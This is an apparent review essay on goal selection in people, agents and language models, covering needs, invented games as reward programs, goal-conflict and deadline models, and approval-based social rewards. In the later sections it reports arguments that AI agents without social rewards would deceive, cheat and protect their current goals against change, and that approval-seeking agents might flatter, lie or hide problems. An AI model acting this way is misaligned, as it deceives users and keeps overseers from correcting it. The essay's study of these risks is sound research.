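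*Active inference* (2019), an earlier paper on agents that learn preferences, reports that they can become "hole-seeking" in a game whose designers meant the holes to be bad. These agents acquire goals that nobody gave them because they learn to prefer what they encounter often, but what is common in an environment may be useless or harmful. Sajid and colleagues also warn that the designer loses the usual way of controlling the agent, and they advise against using the method for self-driving cars.

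### Is meaning a need of its own?

A clerk may predict every hour of her working day and still wonder what it is for. She has certainty but lacks meaning, the sense that her experience, actions and identity fit together. Dweck treats meaning as part of self-coherence.

Steven Heine, Travis Proulx and Kathleen Vohs went further in 2006 with the meaning maintenance model. They proposed that people need a web of expected relations between things, and that when an event breaks one part of the web, people strengthen another part, even an unrelated one. In their model, rejection, uncertainty, injured self-esteem and thoughts of death all threaten the same need.

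In one of Proulx and Heine's experiments, a second experimenter replaced the first partway through without participants noticing. These participants then set a higher bail for a prostitute than people who kept the same experimenter. Proulx and Heine interpret the higher bail as affirming a moral rule to restore meaning. In another experiment, people who had read an absurd story based on Kafka became better at picking up hidden patterns in strings of letters.

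These results fit the model, but they don't distinguish a need for meaning from a need for certainty. When the experimenter changes, a prediction fails, and an agent with only a need for certainty might also respond by looking harder for patterns.

An experiment by Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec (2008) comes closer to separating them. They paid students to build Lego figures, paying less for each successive figure. For some students, the finished figures accumulated on the desk. For others, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student built the next. The first group built 10.6 figures on average and the second 7.2. Both groups had the same pay schedule and could see what would happen next, so certainty can't easily explain the gap. Competence might, because the students in the second group saw the effects of their work disappear.

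Self-determination theorists see meaning mostly as a result of satisfying other needs. Frank Martela, Richard Ryan and Michael Steger (2018) found that autonomy, competence, relatedness and beneficence, the sense of doing good for others, each helped predict how meaningful people found their lives. These correlations could arise because satisfying those needs makes life feel meaningful, or because people with a sense of meaning feel more capable and connected. A stronger test would change how much sense people's activities make to them while holding the other satisfactions constant.

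Nick Chater and George Loewenstein (2016) propose a drive for sense-making that competes with other wants. They argue that people look for simple descriptions of what they know, and that this drive helps explain curiosity, boredom and why people sometimes avoid information. For example, a person whose account of her marriage makes sense may prefer not to read a letter that would ruin that account. The proposal differs here from active inference, in which the term for expected information gain is never negative and so can never favour ignorance.

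"Meaning" can also refer to how a person interprets an event, and there is better evidence that this shapes goals. Molden and Dweck's *Finding "Meaning" in Psychology* describes an experiment on students whose self-esteem had suffered after a failure. Students who had been led to see ability as fixed mostly chose to look at the work of students who had done very badly, while those led to see it as improvable mostly studied the strategies of students who had done much better. The experiment shows that interpretation directs motivation, but it does not show that people need meaning.

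### Shorter descriptions

The closest formal counterpart to sense-making comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber, whom Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, credits with the first formal methods for artificial curiosity. Schmidhuber's agent stores its experience in compressed form and receives a reward whenever it finds a way to compress it further:

$$R = L_{\text{before}}(h) - L_{\text{after}}(h)$$

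Here $h$ is the history of experience so far and $L$ is the number of bits needed to store it. Suppose the woman hears 64 notes, each at one of eight pitches. Stored separately, they take 3 bits each, or 192 in all. She then notices that the passage is one eight-note phrase played eight times. The phrase takes 24 bits and the instruction to repeat it perhaps 10, so she has saved 158 bits. She would save no bits on random notes, because they have no pattern.

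She can also earn this reward by finding order in something she heard last week, which doesn't require a new observation the way looking at the note beside the doors did. Compression progress also gives her a reason to prefer the piano to a game on her phone, if the piece has more structure left to discover.

Bach's MicroPsi includes an aesthetic need, which covers both a liking for pleasant sights and sounds and a liking for simple and elegant representations. Because the satisfaction of a need in MicroPsi fades over time, an agent would keep looking for order after it had made sense of everything familiar.

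Neither model covers meaning in the psychologists' sense. Taking apart a Lego figure doesn't make its builder's day harder to describe. "I failed because I lack talent" is about as short as "I failed because I practised badly", but the two led students in Dweck's studies to opposite goals. Measuring an explanation's length leaves out what it implies about the person and what she should do next.

### Goals that divide up experience

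*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) starts from the idea that how we interpret things depends on our goals. Someone planning a walk to the park may have six routes. If she only wants to get there, all six are equivalent. If she also wants coffee on the way, they form two groups, those that pass her café and those that don't. Amir and colleagues call such groups telic states, from the Greek word for purpose. They take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a seventh-century Buddhist philosopher, who held that we group things under a concept, such as "cup", because they serve the same purpose.

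Formally, a goal $g$ is an order of preference over probability distributions of experience, where an experience is a sequence of observations and actions. A telic state is a set of distributions that the goal ranks equally. The agent's way of acting, its policy $\pi$, produces one distribution, $P_\pi$, and its distance from a telic state $S$ is

$$R = \min_{P \in S} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_\pi)$$

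The agent learns by changing its policy to shorten the distance to a state it wants.

Amir and colleagues use this to address a problem with ranking goals by their value. If a goal determines what is valuable, using value to choose the goal is circular. A higher-level preference between goals would itself need justifying, and so on without end. They propose instead to judge a goal by the telic states it creates. A goal should divide experience finely enough to guide action, and the agent should be able to reach every resulting state through a series of changes to its policy, each small enough for it to manage. In the opening of a chess game, developing the pieces and controlling the centre meets these conditions, but checkmate does not, because nobody can plan that far ahead.

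In their worked example, an agent takes 30 random steps along a corridor from position 0, with food between 1 and 3 and a puff of air between −3 and −1. The agent notices a difference between its chances of ending at each only if the difference is at least 10 percentage points. With its default steps, both chances are about 14%. If it drifts to the right so that it ends at 2 on average, the chance of the puff falls only to 11%. If it also halves the spread of its steps, the chances become 28% for food and 10% for the puff. Together, these two changes take about 0.46 bits per step, within the agent's limit of 1 bit.

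Amir and colleagues report that the food falls out of reach when it moves half a unit further away, and their algorithm then adds an intermediate goal between the agent's default behaviour and the food. By their printed formulas, the agent could still reach the food, with chances of 28% and 8% for about the same change, so the simulation may have used different settings. The method is still sensible, because it replaces a goal the agent can't yet act on with one it can.

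It is a weak basis for ranking goals, though. Lying on the sofa is entirely controllable, and an agent can make a goal easier by lowering its standards. For example, if the agent in the corridor noticed a difference of 3 points, drifting to the right would be enough to meet its goal. The algorithm also needs a current goal, so it explains how an agent might revise a goal but not how the agent gets its first one.

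Amir and colleagues suggest that their approach could also help with choices that change a person's preferences, such as becoming a parent. The person could choose based on how their new goals would organise their experience. However, the first months with a baby would score poorly on control, and many people choose to have children anyway.

The circle they describe arises only if all value comes from goals. In the models with standing needs, food is valuable to a hungry agent before it has any goal of eating, so the agent can rank goals by how well they would meet its needs. Control would then help rule out goals the agent can't pursue. The woman could manage dinner, the piano or the letter this afternoon, so the choice between them would still depend on her needs.

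## Invented games: goals built from parts of earlier goals

A need for competence might explain why a child alone in a bedroom starts a game, but not why the game is to bounce a ball off the wall into a bin. Adults set equally particular goals, as Gareth Wild did when he decided to park in every space of one supermarket's car park. He had never done this before, so he can't have learned the goal the way Psi theory would suggest, from past satisfaction.

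Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) propose in *Goals as reward-producing programs* that people create new goals by recombining familiar parts. They represent a goal as a short computer program that takes a record of what someone did and returns a score. They asked people to invent games, translated the games into programs, and built a model that generates new ones.

### Ninety-eight games in a simulated bedroom

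The researchers placed adults in a simulated bedroom with balls, blocks, a bin and ordinary furniture. Each person had to invent a single-player game with a scoring system, using only what was in the room. They could explore first and revise the game after playing it. Of the 192 people the researchers contacted, 114 finished. They earned $10, plus $2 if the game met the rules, and nobody asked them to be creative. The researchers removed duplicates, unclear games, games that broke the rules and two that were too complex to model, which left 98 games.

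Eighty of the games involved throwing. Players mostly threw balls and stacked blocks. A few threw blocks, but nobody stacked balls. One player who chose a large beach ball specified that it should land on the bin, since it wouldn't fit inside. The software lets people throw anything they can pick up, so these choices reflect what players already knew about physical objects.

The room also influenced the games. It came in three versions with different numbers of objects. *Creativity, Compositionality, and Common Sense in Human Goal Generation* (Davidson, Gureckis and Lake, 2022), an earlier paper on the same games, reports that only 36% of the games from the fullest room would have worked in the emptiest one. Players could easily have invented games that worked in all three rooms, which had the same furniture and shared many movable objects.

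### A game as a program

One player's game was to throw a dodgeball into the bin from a metre away, for one point each time. These are the main lines of its program:

| Program | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(exists (?d - dodgeball ?h - hexagonal_bin)` | The game involves a dodgeball, *d*, and the bin, *h*. |
| `(then` | The next three things must happen in order, without a gap. |
| `(once (and (agent_holds ?d) (= (distance agent ?h) 1)))` | The player holds the ball one metre from the bin. |
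| `(hold (and (not (agent_holds ?d)) (in_motion ?d)))` | The ball leaves the player's hands and keeps moving. |
| `(once (and (not (in_motion ?d)) (in ?h ?d)))` | The ball comes to rest in the bin. |
| `(count-nonoverlapping throwBallToBinFromOneMeter)` | The player gets one point each time the whole sequence happens. |

The program has to describe a sequence of events because a snapshot of a ball in a bin doesn't show whether the player threw it or put it there. Many of the robot goals described earlier, such as moving a hand to a point, can be checked from a single snapshot.

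Small edits produce new games. If the ball must also touch a wall during its flight, the game becomes bouncing a ball off the wall into the bin. Another player dropped the distance rule and took away a point for every five throws. That program needs a second part that counts throws wherever they land, and the score is the number of hits minus a fifth of the throws.

Davidson and Gureckis (2024) argue in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning* that turning every goal directly into a reward function seems insufficient for agents that set their own tasks. A goal program still returns a number, so it is compatible with the reward hypothesis, but it also has parts that an agent can inspect and swap.

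The researchers translated the games by hand and accept that some meaning was lost. With three hits in seven throws, for example, the second program gives 1.6 points. By the player's own description, the score should be 2, because only one set of five throws is complete. In the preprint of the study, *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) compared the programs with recordings of play and found that 56 of the 98 players did everything the program for their game required, and 86 did at least one part of it. The others may have failed at their own games or not tried, so the comparison can't show how many translations were wrong.

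The programs contain 126 different patterns, not counting differences in which objects they refer to. Five patterns account for 47.5% of all uses, and 63 appear only once. Davidson and colleagues interpret the common patterns as evidence that people reuse parts, and the rare ones as evidence of creativity.

The figure for reuse partly reflects the popularity of throwing. The language describes a typical throw as holding, flying and landing, so eighty throwing games share those parts however the players thought of them. Each person also contributed only one game, so the data can't show anyone reusing parts of their own earlier goals.

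### How the model invents games

The model combines a score for how human-like a program is with a search for programs that score well. The score, which the researchers call fitness, is a weighted sum of 89 features:

$$f(g) = \sum_j \theta_j\,\phi_j(g)$$

Here $\phi_j(g)$ is the value of feature $j$ for game $g$, and $\theta_j$ is its weight. Some features measure how closely short stretches of the program resemble the human games. Others indicate whether the program uses every object it names, or whether any player in the recordings did what a condition describes.

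To learn the weights, the researchers made damaged copies of the human games. They deleted a random piece of a program, filled the hole with random code that obeyed the language's grammar, and repeated this to get 1,024 damaged copies of each game. Training then adjusted the weights to reduce

$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{f(g^+)}}{e^{f(g^+)} + \sum_k e^{f(g_k^-)}}$$

where $g^+$ is a human game and the $g_k^-$ are damaged ones. With three damaged games, $L$ is 1.39 if all four games score the same, 0.34 if the human game scores 2 points higher, and 0.05 if it scores 4 points higher. Training therefore concentrates on damaged games that still score nearly as well as human ones.

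The weights also work for games outside the training set. When the researchers trained on 78 of the human games, the other 20 scored almost the same on average (36.55, against 36.58 for the training games).

Simple throwing games score highest, so a search for high scores alone would probably produce many versions of throwing a ball. The researchers instead used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts games into 2,000 niches. A game's niche depends on how many parts it has, whether the player must first rearrange the room, and which of nine typical activities its parts resemble.

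The search starts from random programs. At each step it picks a stored game, changes it and scores the result. The new game enters its niche if the niche is empty or holds a lower-scoring game. Some changes rewrite a piece at random, while others swap pieces between two games. For example, swapping the endings of "throw a ball into the bin" and "throw a block onto the desk" gives "throw a ball onto the desk".

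After about six million attempted changes, every niche had a game, and half of the games scored above the median human game. Six million programs drawn at random filled only 251 niches, mostly with low-scoring games. Scores also fell sharply when the researchers stopped the search from swapping pieces between games. Recombination makes this search more efficient, although people may search differently.

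The researchers also removed the two features based on recordings of play. The share of games in which every part appeared somewhere in the recordings fell from 76% to 29%. They interpret this as evidence that physical common sense matters, but the test used the same recordings as the features, so a large drop was almost guaranteed.

### How people rated the games

A hundred new participants rated three sets of 30 games. The first set was human. The second, "matched" set came from the model and filled the same niches as the human games. The third, "unmatched" set came from niches that contained no human game. The language model GPT-4 turned all the programs into plain English, including the human ones. The average ratings, from 1 to 5, were:

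| Measure | Human | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

Human and matched games showed no statistically significant differences on these measures or the three others. The matched games weren't simply copies of the human games. The researchers checked which recordings of play fulfilled some part of each game, and only 7 of the 30 pairs shared more than half of their recordings.

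Davidson and colleagues' evidence only weakly supports their conclusion that people can't distinguish matched games from human ones, because the raters hardly agreed with each other. Their agreement on human-likeness was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the researchers' statistical model, human games led matched ones by 0.20 on human-likeness, with a standard error of 0.27. That result is compatible with a true lead of 0.7, which would be more than half of matched games' 1.20 lead over unmatched ones.

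The search had also picked the matched games for their high fitness. When Davidson and colleagues adjusted for fitness, the human games' lead grew to 0.61, just short of statistical significance (P = 0.056). People may notice something in human games that the 89 features don't capture. GPT-4's rewording could have hidden some of it, since even the human games averaged less than 3, the rating for "moderately human-like".

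The unmatched games did clearly worse, so the model does worst where its goals are newest. This matters because 1,953 of the 2,000 niches contain no human game. In one unmatched game, the player throws golf balls into a bin and stacks blocks, but loses four points for every golf ball that stops in the bin, so the best strategy is to leave the golf balls alone. The throwing and the stacking each make sense, but the whole game doesn't, and anyone who imagined playing it would probably notice.

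### Imagining the game before choosing it

Collins, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Generation and Evaluation in the Human Invention Process*, studied whether people imagine playing the games they invent, using 484 board games, each invented by a different person. The inventors had first rated eleven simple games, including noughts and crosses, for either fun or fairness. Many combined rules they had just seen, but some added new ones, such as winning by making an L-shape from five pieces.

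In the researchers' model, the chance that someone submits game $g$ is

$$P(g) \propto P_{\text{proposal}}(g)\,e^{\theta U(g)}$$

$P_{\text{proposal}}$ is how likely the game is to come to mind after the games the person has seen, which the researchers estimated with a language model. $U$ is how much fun the game seems after simulated novices have played it. It depends on whether the game is balanced, rewarding to think about and a reasonable length. The weight $\theta$ sets how much $U$ matters. If $\theta$ is 1, a game that is half as likely to come to mind as another but scores one point higher for fun is about 1.4 times as likely to be submitted.

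The model fitted the invented games better with the term for fun than without it. Collins and colleagues describe the result as preliminary. They saw only the games people submitted, not the ideas people rejected. They also haven't yet tested a simpler explanation, that people judge whether a description sounds fun without imagining any moves.

### From an invented goal to an adopted one

In both experiments, the researchers asked for a game, so the results don't show when people would invent a goal unasked or why they would pursue it instead of something else. The fitness score has no variable for what the player needs or could learn. Davidson and colleagues suggest adding terms for curiosity, empowerment or learning progress. Byers, Zhao and Niv, in *Modeling Goal Selection with Program Synthesis*, propose using programs to make it easier to choose among many possible goals.

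Recombination would fit well with models based on needs. CLARION's formula could rank a duet with Ana above dinner, but it didn't explain how the woman with a free afternoon thought of a duet. She could have combined Ana, from her memories of dinner, with the piano, from her practice. The formula could then use her needs to rank the duet against the alternatives.

Some rules for ranking goals also need an estimate of each goal's difficulty, which may be hard to make for a goal nobody has tried. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, collected 394 goals that people made up for a game of launching a ball. Before people tried their own goals, their difficulty ratings showed no reliable relation to how precise the shot had to be. After they tried them, there was a weak correlation of 0.22. An agent might therefore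 have to try a new goal before it could rank it well. Because each person contributed up to five goals, the data could also show whether people reuse parts of their own earlier goals.

The parts still need an explanation. The researchers wrote the programming language after reading the games, and supplied its basic terms, such as holding, touching and being inside. The language gives the model far more possible goals than the robots that practised reaching and stacking had, but people still defined which goals were possible. Davidson and colleagues also acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to write a goal like doing well in school as a program.

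The programs explain little about persistence. Fewer than half of the players specified when their game ended, and a game without such a rule ends when the player decides to stop. The dodgeball program scores the hundredth successful throw the same as the first, so it can't predict when the player will get bored. A program for Gareth Wild's goal could count the parking spaces he had used, but it couldn't predict whether he would keep going until the last one.

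## Social connection: how approval could produce long-term goals

An 18-year-old who decides to become a doctor may need 15 years to reach that goal, and she can't have learned from experience that being a doctor satisfies any of her needs. Mark Muraven, a psychologist at the University at Albany, traces such long-term goals back to a baby's need to be held. He proposes in his Goal Dynamics model (GOLDY, 2025) that conflict between a few simple needs pushes a child to find new goals, which become more abstract and long-term as the process repeats.

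### From being held to a career

In this model, only concrete and immediate things can satisfy a baby's needs. She wants her father within reach, but she isn't interested in love or approval yet. She also wants to explore, to have some control over events and to feel competent. These needs soon conflict. She can't explore while her father holds her, so her urge to explore grows until he puts her down, and then her urge to be near him grows.

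She could go back and forth, but Muraven thinks this fails in the long run because neither need stays satisfied. He compares it to a livelock, in which a system keeps working without making progress. The child therefore tries other things until she finds one that partly serves both needs, and this becomes a goal in its own right. The chain might run like this:

1. **Being held.** Contact satisfies the need for closeness but prevents her from exploring.
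2. **A smile across the room.** Smiles have often come with being held, so she learns to accept a smile as a partial substitute. She can now crawl to the cupboard, as long as she can look back and see her father smiling.
3. **Praise.** A smile works only within sight. At school, she finds that a good drawing earns praise when she gets home, and making it also serves her need for competence.
4. **A career.** Medicine offers her the respect of people she has never met, along with skills that take years to master.

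Muraven describes the second step in detail and lists verbal approval, grades and acceptance by society among the later steps. Children find their solutions by chance, by copying others or by being taught, and they drop the ones that make things worse. One child may discover that reading wins approval and satisfies her curiosity, and another may discover the same about sport.

In GOLDY, unlike the earlier models, conflict prompts the agent to look for goals that serve two needs at once, like the duet with Ana. But Muraven's outline of the model has no rule for how much conflict starts a search or how strong the new goal will be.

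There is also a simpler explanation. Muraven (2017), in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, suggested that a familiar way of meeting a need loses its effect with repetition, so people look for new ways. A child could then acquire new goals without any conflict. The two explanations lead to different predictions about a child who can explore freely while her father carries her. If conflict matters most, she should be slower to start seeking smiles from a distance than a child who has to choose between exploring and being carried.

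### When two goals compete for time

Psychologists have studied conflict between goals much more precisely in adults. In a 2007 experiment, Aaron Schmidt and Richard DeShon asked people to write class schedules for students at two fictitious colleges before a shared deadline, while new students kept joining each college's queue. People mostly worked on the longer queue at first, but switched to the shorter one as the deadline approached.

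Vancouver, Weinhardt and Schmidt (2010), in *A Formal, Computational Theory of Multiple-Goal Pursuit*, reproduced this reversal with a model that multiplies two numbers for each goal. The first is valence, the value of working on the goal now, which grows with the distance still to cover. The second is expectancy, the perceived chance of finishing in time. In a later version, expectancy is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma\,(T_A - T_R)}}$$

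where $T_A$ is the time available, $T_R$ is the time required and $\gamma$ is the person's sensitivity to the difference between them. If the two times are equal, the person gives herself an even chance.

Suppose a pianist has two pieces to learn for the same recital. One needs six more hours of practice and the other needs three. If valence equals the hours required and $\gamma$ is 1, the scores are:

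| Hours left | Long piece | Short piece |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 × 0.98 = **5.9** | 3 × 1.00 = 3.0 |
| 4 | 6 × 0.12 = 0.7 | 3 × 0.73 = **2.2** |

With ten hours left, she works on the piece that needs more practice. If she does nothing until four hours are left, that piece is nearly hopeless, so she works on the other.

This model has trouble when goals have different deadlines, because the only effect of a nearer deadline is to make success less likely. It therefore predicts that people will favour the goal with more time left. Ballard, Vancouver and Neal, in *On the pursuit of multiple goals with different deadlines*, added two ways for a near deadline to motivate people. In their revised model, valence depends on time pressure, the ratio of time required to time available, and people discount goals that are further away:

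$$U = \frac{\kappa\,(T_R/T_A)\,E}{1 + \Gamma\,T_A}$$

Here $U$ is the priority of the goal, $\kappa$ is its importance and $\Gamma$ is how steeply the person discounts the future. Suppose one piece needs 6 hours of practice with 10 hours left, and another needs 12 hours with 20 left. The original model scores them 5.9 and 12.0, so the pianist starts with the one due later. With $\kappa$ at 1 and $\Gamma$ at 0.1, the revised model scores them 0.29 and 0.20, so she starts with the one due sooner.

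Ballard and colleagues tested the models with a farming game. Students looked after two crops but could water only one each week, and each crop had to reach 180 cm by the end of its season. One crop always had 30 weeks to grow 90 cm. The other had 10 to 50 weeks to grow 30 to 150 cm. When one crop's season ended before the other's, a new crop replaced it, so the students never had a week with only one crop to look after.

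In the second of four experiments, with 36 students, the researchers adjusted the growth rates to keep time pressure constant. A crop with 90 cm left to grow gained 18 cm per watering if it had 10 weeks left, and 6 cm if it had 30. The published coefficients imply that students chose this crop about 60% of the time when it had 10 weeks left and 41% when it had 50. The distance left to grow mattered somewhat less. With 30 weeks left, students chose a crop about 45% of the time if it had 30 cm to grow and 57% if it had 150 cm.

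In the third experiment, students neglected crops that would easily reach the target and crops that had almost no chance of reaching it, especially when deadlines were short. Across all four experiments, the version with time pressure and discounting best described 123 of the 178 students, compared with 15 for the original model. The later *A General Architecture for Modeling the Dynamics of Goal-Directed Motivation and Decision-Making* combines distance, time to the deadline and the required rate of progress.

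The preference for near deadlines may owe as much to planning as to discounting. A student who waters the 10-week crop first has time to recover from a run of poor growth, and the 30-week crop can wait. The analysis also left out all choices after either crop had reached its target or its deadline, so a student who finished the urgent crop and then gave all her attention to the other would appear to care little about the later deadline. Rewarding students for each crop on a date unrelated to its deadline would help separate the two explanations.

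Progress may also keep people committed to a goal. In *Building momentum*, Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) found that people favour goals on which they have already made progress, even though this lowered their performance in the experiment. In their model, rewards along the way build momentum, which keeps a person on course when conditions change. This suggests a different switching threshold from the one in Psi theory, which rises with the strength of the current motive. That motive weakens as the need approaches its set point, so a Psi agent should become easier to distract as it nears its goal, while a person with momentum should become harder to distract.

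### When switching isn't enough

The students never needed a new goal, because they could divide their time between the two they had. A baby could often do the same. Suppose the gap in each of her needs grows by 1 point a minute while she neglects it and shrinks by 3 points a minute while she attends to it. She can keep each gap steady with a quarter of her time, so she can alternate between two needs indefinitely.

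If serving a need closes its gap by only half a point a minute, each need takes two-thirds of her time, so she can't keep up with both. But if a smile stopped the closeness gap from growing while she explored, she could spend two-thirds of her time exploring and a third in her father's arms, and neither gap would grow over time.

So conflict alone doesn't force a child to find new goals. GOLDY also needs the assumption that she is short of time, or that conflict bothers her even when switching works. Muraven says conflict is unpleasant, but the model would have to specify how unpleasant it is compared with the effort of finding a new goal.

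Compromises may also be rare and less efficient than pursuing one goal, as Muraven acknowledged in 2017. Studying in a group, for example, serves both friendship and achievement, but people may learn less than they would alone. When a situation highlights one goal, people are also less likely to choose an activity that serves several.

The farming game could test GOLDY's central step with one change. The experimenter could hide a sprinkler that waters both crops a little, and see whether students search for it more when the crops compete harder for their time.

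### Sympathy and approval as built-in rewards

Discounting makes the medical career harder to explain. If $\Gamma$ is 1 per year, discounting divides the value of a goal 15 years away by 16, while an evening out tonight keeps nearly all of its value. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that people rarely pursue such goals for the distant outcome. He says something must reward the 18-year-old today for taking a chemistry class, and that this reward is almost always approval. She enjoys telling her friends about the plan, or imagining their admiration. Someone saving for a car feels the same kind of pride each time she puts money aside.

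Byrnes proposes that the brain has a circuit for social rewards, whose effects depend on whether we see another person as a friend and whether that person is thinking about us. *Social drives 1* (2025) names four kinds of reward:

| | They are thinking about us | They aren't thinking about us |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Approval: we want them to like us and what we do | Sympathy: we want them to be happy |
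| **Enemy** | Provocation: we want to pick a fight | Schadenfreude: we want them to suffer |

Thoughts can trigger these rewards too. Byrnes compares this to fear of a spider, which persists when a person closes her eyes because she still believes the spider is there. Similarly, imagining a friend's admiration gives a weaker version of the pleasure of receiving it. *Social drives 2* (2025) suggests that people may do this thousands of times a day, often without noticing, and that this is why they take pride in following rules when nobody is watching.

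Muraven and Byrnes agree that approval leads to long-term goals, but they disagree about where the wish for approval comes from. In GOLDY, it develops from the need to be close to a caregiver, whereas Byrnes thinks it evolved as an innate drive. Byrnes also argues that a learned desire lasts only while it keeps predicting a reward. If children liked smiles only because hugs followed, smiles should gradually lose their appeal once the hugs stop, yet adults still enjoy praise. Muraven could answer that praise still predicts other benefits, such as help, friendship and evidence of competence. A useful test would be whether adults enjoy praise from strangers who can offer none of these.

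The evidence for Byrnes's circuit is thin. He acknowledges that neuroscientists haven't identified the groups of neurons that would register a person as friend or enemy, and he supports the theory mainly with everyday examples. He can also attribute almost any persistence to imagined approval, because the theory allows it to motivate people without their noticing. Someone who practises the piano alone for ten years might do so because she enjoys the music, feels herself improving or imagines an audience. The theory would be easier to test if it predicted when she would stop.

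### Why an agent without these rewards might be ruthless

If an engineer secretly pressed a reward button whenever she noticed her robot following a rule, Byrnes thinks the robot would learn to want her to notice it following rules. It would face no penalty for breaking a rule out of her sight. People with approval reward feel some discomfort even when nobody sees them break a rule, because their own brains respond to what they are thinking.

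Byrnes extends this to agents that plan far ahead. An agent that cares only about outcomes has reason to treat people as tools or obstacles, since it has no direct concern for their feelings. It also has reason to protect its present goals, because it is less likely to bring about an outcome it no longer wants. People are often glad when their own goals change, and Byrnes attributes this to approval as well, since we want to have desires that the people we admire would admire. He expects powerful agents trained by reinforcement learning to lack such rewards unless programmers add them. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* describes the result as an artificial superintelligence that would lie, cheat and steal whenever doing so benefited it.

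Sympathy might also prevent ruthlessness, since an agent rewarded for other people's happiness would care about them directly. But Byrnes points out that sympathy alone can lead people to behave badly. The easiest way to stop feeling a friend's pain may be to look away, or to decide that she isn't really a friend. Sympathy also gives people some reason to slip a harmless antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. The desire for approval usually stops them, because they know she would disapprove. The best argument for building in both rewards is that each limits some of the other's bad effects.

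### Raising an agent that wants approval

Muraven proposes building artificial agents modeled on GOLDY. The designer would give an agent several simple needs with measurable outcomes, including a desire for human approval, and place it in a supportive environment. As the agent resolved conflicts between its needs, it would form more complex goals and require less supervision. Muraven expects these conflicts to stop the agent from pursuing one goal at the expense of everything else, although needs with set points can still lead an agent to stockpile resources.

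*Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (Muraven, 2017) adds a fatigue mechanism. The longer the agent holds back its other goals, the weaker its restraint becomes, until it switches to one of them even if it enjoys what it is doing. The idea comes from research suggesting that self-control runs down with use, but a 2016 replication by 23 laboratories found an effect close to zero. A designer could program the mechanism even if people don't have it. It would limit how long an agent spends on a badly chosen goal, but it wouldn't prevent harmful acts that take only a moment.

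Muraven acknowledges that nobody can predict exactly what such an agent will come to want, because its development is chaotic. He argues that its starting needs and environment still shape the result, as they do with children, and that people could intervene if one goal began to dominate. But intervening might be difficult. Muraven warned in 2017 that removing or changing a goal after training would probably make the whole system fail. He counted this resistance to change as a strength, although it is one only if the agent has developed good goals.

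He also suggests creating many agents with different goals, so that they keep each other in check as members of a society do. This offers some protection if the agents fail in different ways, but much less if the same needs and training give them the same faults.

An approval-seeking agent might also flatter or deceive people. *Social drives 2* lists sycophancy, lying, taking credit and hiding problems among the effects of approval in humans, and suggests that it helps explain why powerful people surround themselves with flunkies. Following Adam Smith, Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) distinguish caring only about reputation, which gives a person a reason to appear to follow a norm, from a sense of "should", which makes her want to meet others' expectations even when she expects no reward.

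Byrnes's answer to the problem of deception is that approval can come from the agent's own thoughts, so planning a lie feels bad before anyone finds out. This would help more if the agent imagined how people would react to the truth than if it imagined how pleased they would be with the lie. Byrnes expects the reluctance to break rules when no one is watching to be small in some cases, and he adds in a comment that he isn't presenting approval reward as a sure solution for AI.

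An agent's goals also depend on whose approval it wants. People care most about the opinions of friends and those they admire. Byrnes notes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. If Muraven's agents lived in a society of their own, they might value each other's approval more than humans' approval, much as agents in the simulated society mostly socialised within their own teams. A designer could make human approval count for more, but would then have to specify which humans.

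Another objection is that a human upbringing works on human brains. Muraven points to thousands of years of experience with good parents and supportive environments, but all of those children already had human needs. Byrnes observes that an AI wouldn't grow up with a human body, at human speed, in a human society. He also cites research on heritability to doubt that upbringing explains most of the differences between adults from the same culture. That research is weaker evidence on whether children need an upbringing at all, because nearly everyone studied had one.

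Muraven responds by proposing to give the agent human-like needs first and then raise it. *Reward Function Design* offers some support by treating human social instincts as evidence that a reward system can produce an agent that isn't ruthless. But if GOLDY is right about children, an agent with needs for closeness and exploration should learn to value approval without the designer adding it, whereas if Byrnes is right, the designer would have to build that in. Nobody yet knows in enough detail how it works in people.

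## What language models pursue when no goal is set

Developers train a language model to predict a vast amount of text, most of it by people, and then to follow instructions and complete tasks. They don't build in a need for approval, competence or company. Some researchers nevertheless let these models choose goals as well as pursue them, for instance in systems that decide which scientific questions to investigate.

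When a model picks a goal that nobody set, there are at least four possible explanations, and they lead to different predictions:

- It imitates the people who wrote its training text. It should then choose much as people do, and its choices should vary between runs about as much as they vary between people.
- Its later training rewarded certain habits, such as finishing tasks. Models from different companies should then behave differently in the same situation.
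- It picks up hints from the prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Its choices should then change with the wording.
- It has something that works like a need. A goal should then become more attractive while the model neglects it, and less attractive once the model has had enough of it.

More than one of these could be true.

### Five models play the alchemy game

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models from 2025 with the 175 students who had played the alchemy game, choosing for themselves which of six potions to brew. Each model played a text version 50 times. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B were general-purpose models. The fifth was Centaur, which its developers had trained on data from psychology experiments to predict human choices.

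The models went through the same practice rounds, free rounds and surprise test as the students, but they could also see a record of every earlier attempt. The averages were:

| | People | Gemini | GPT-5 | Claude | Qwen3 | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free rounds that succeeded | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Rounds spent on easy (two-ingredient) potions | 61% | 62% | 93% | 62% | 88% | 63% |
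| Rounds that repeated the last potion | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Variety of potions (1 to 6) | 5.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| Test score on the six potions | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
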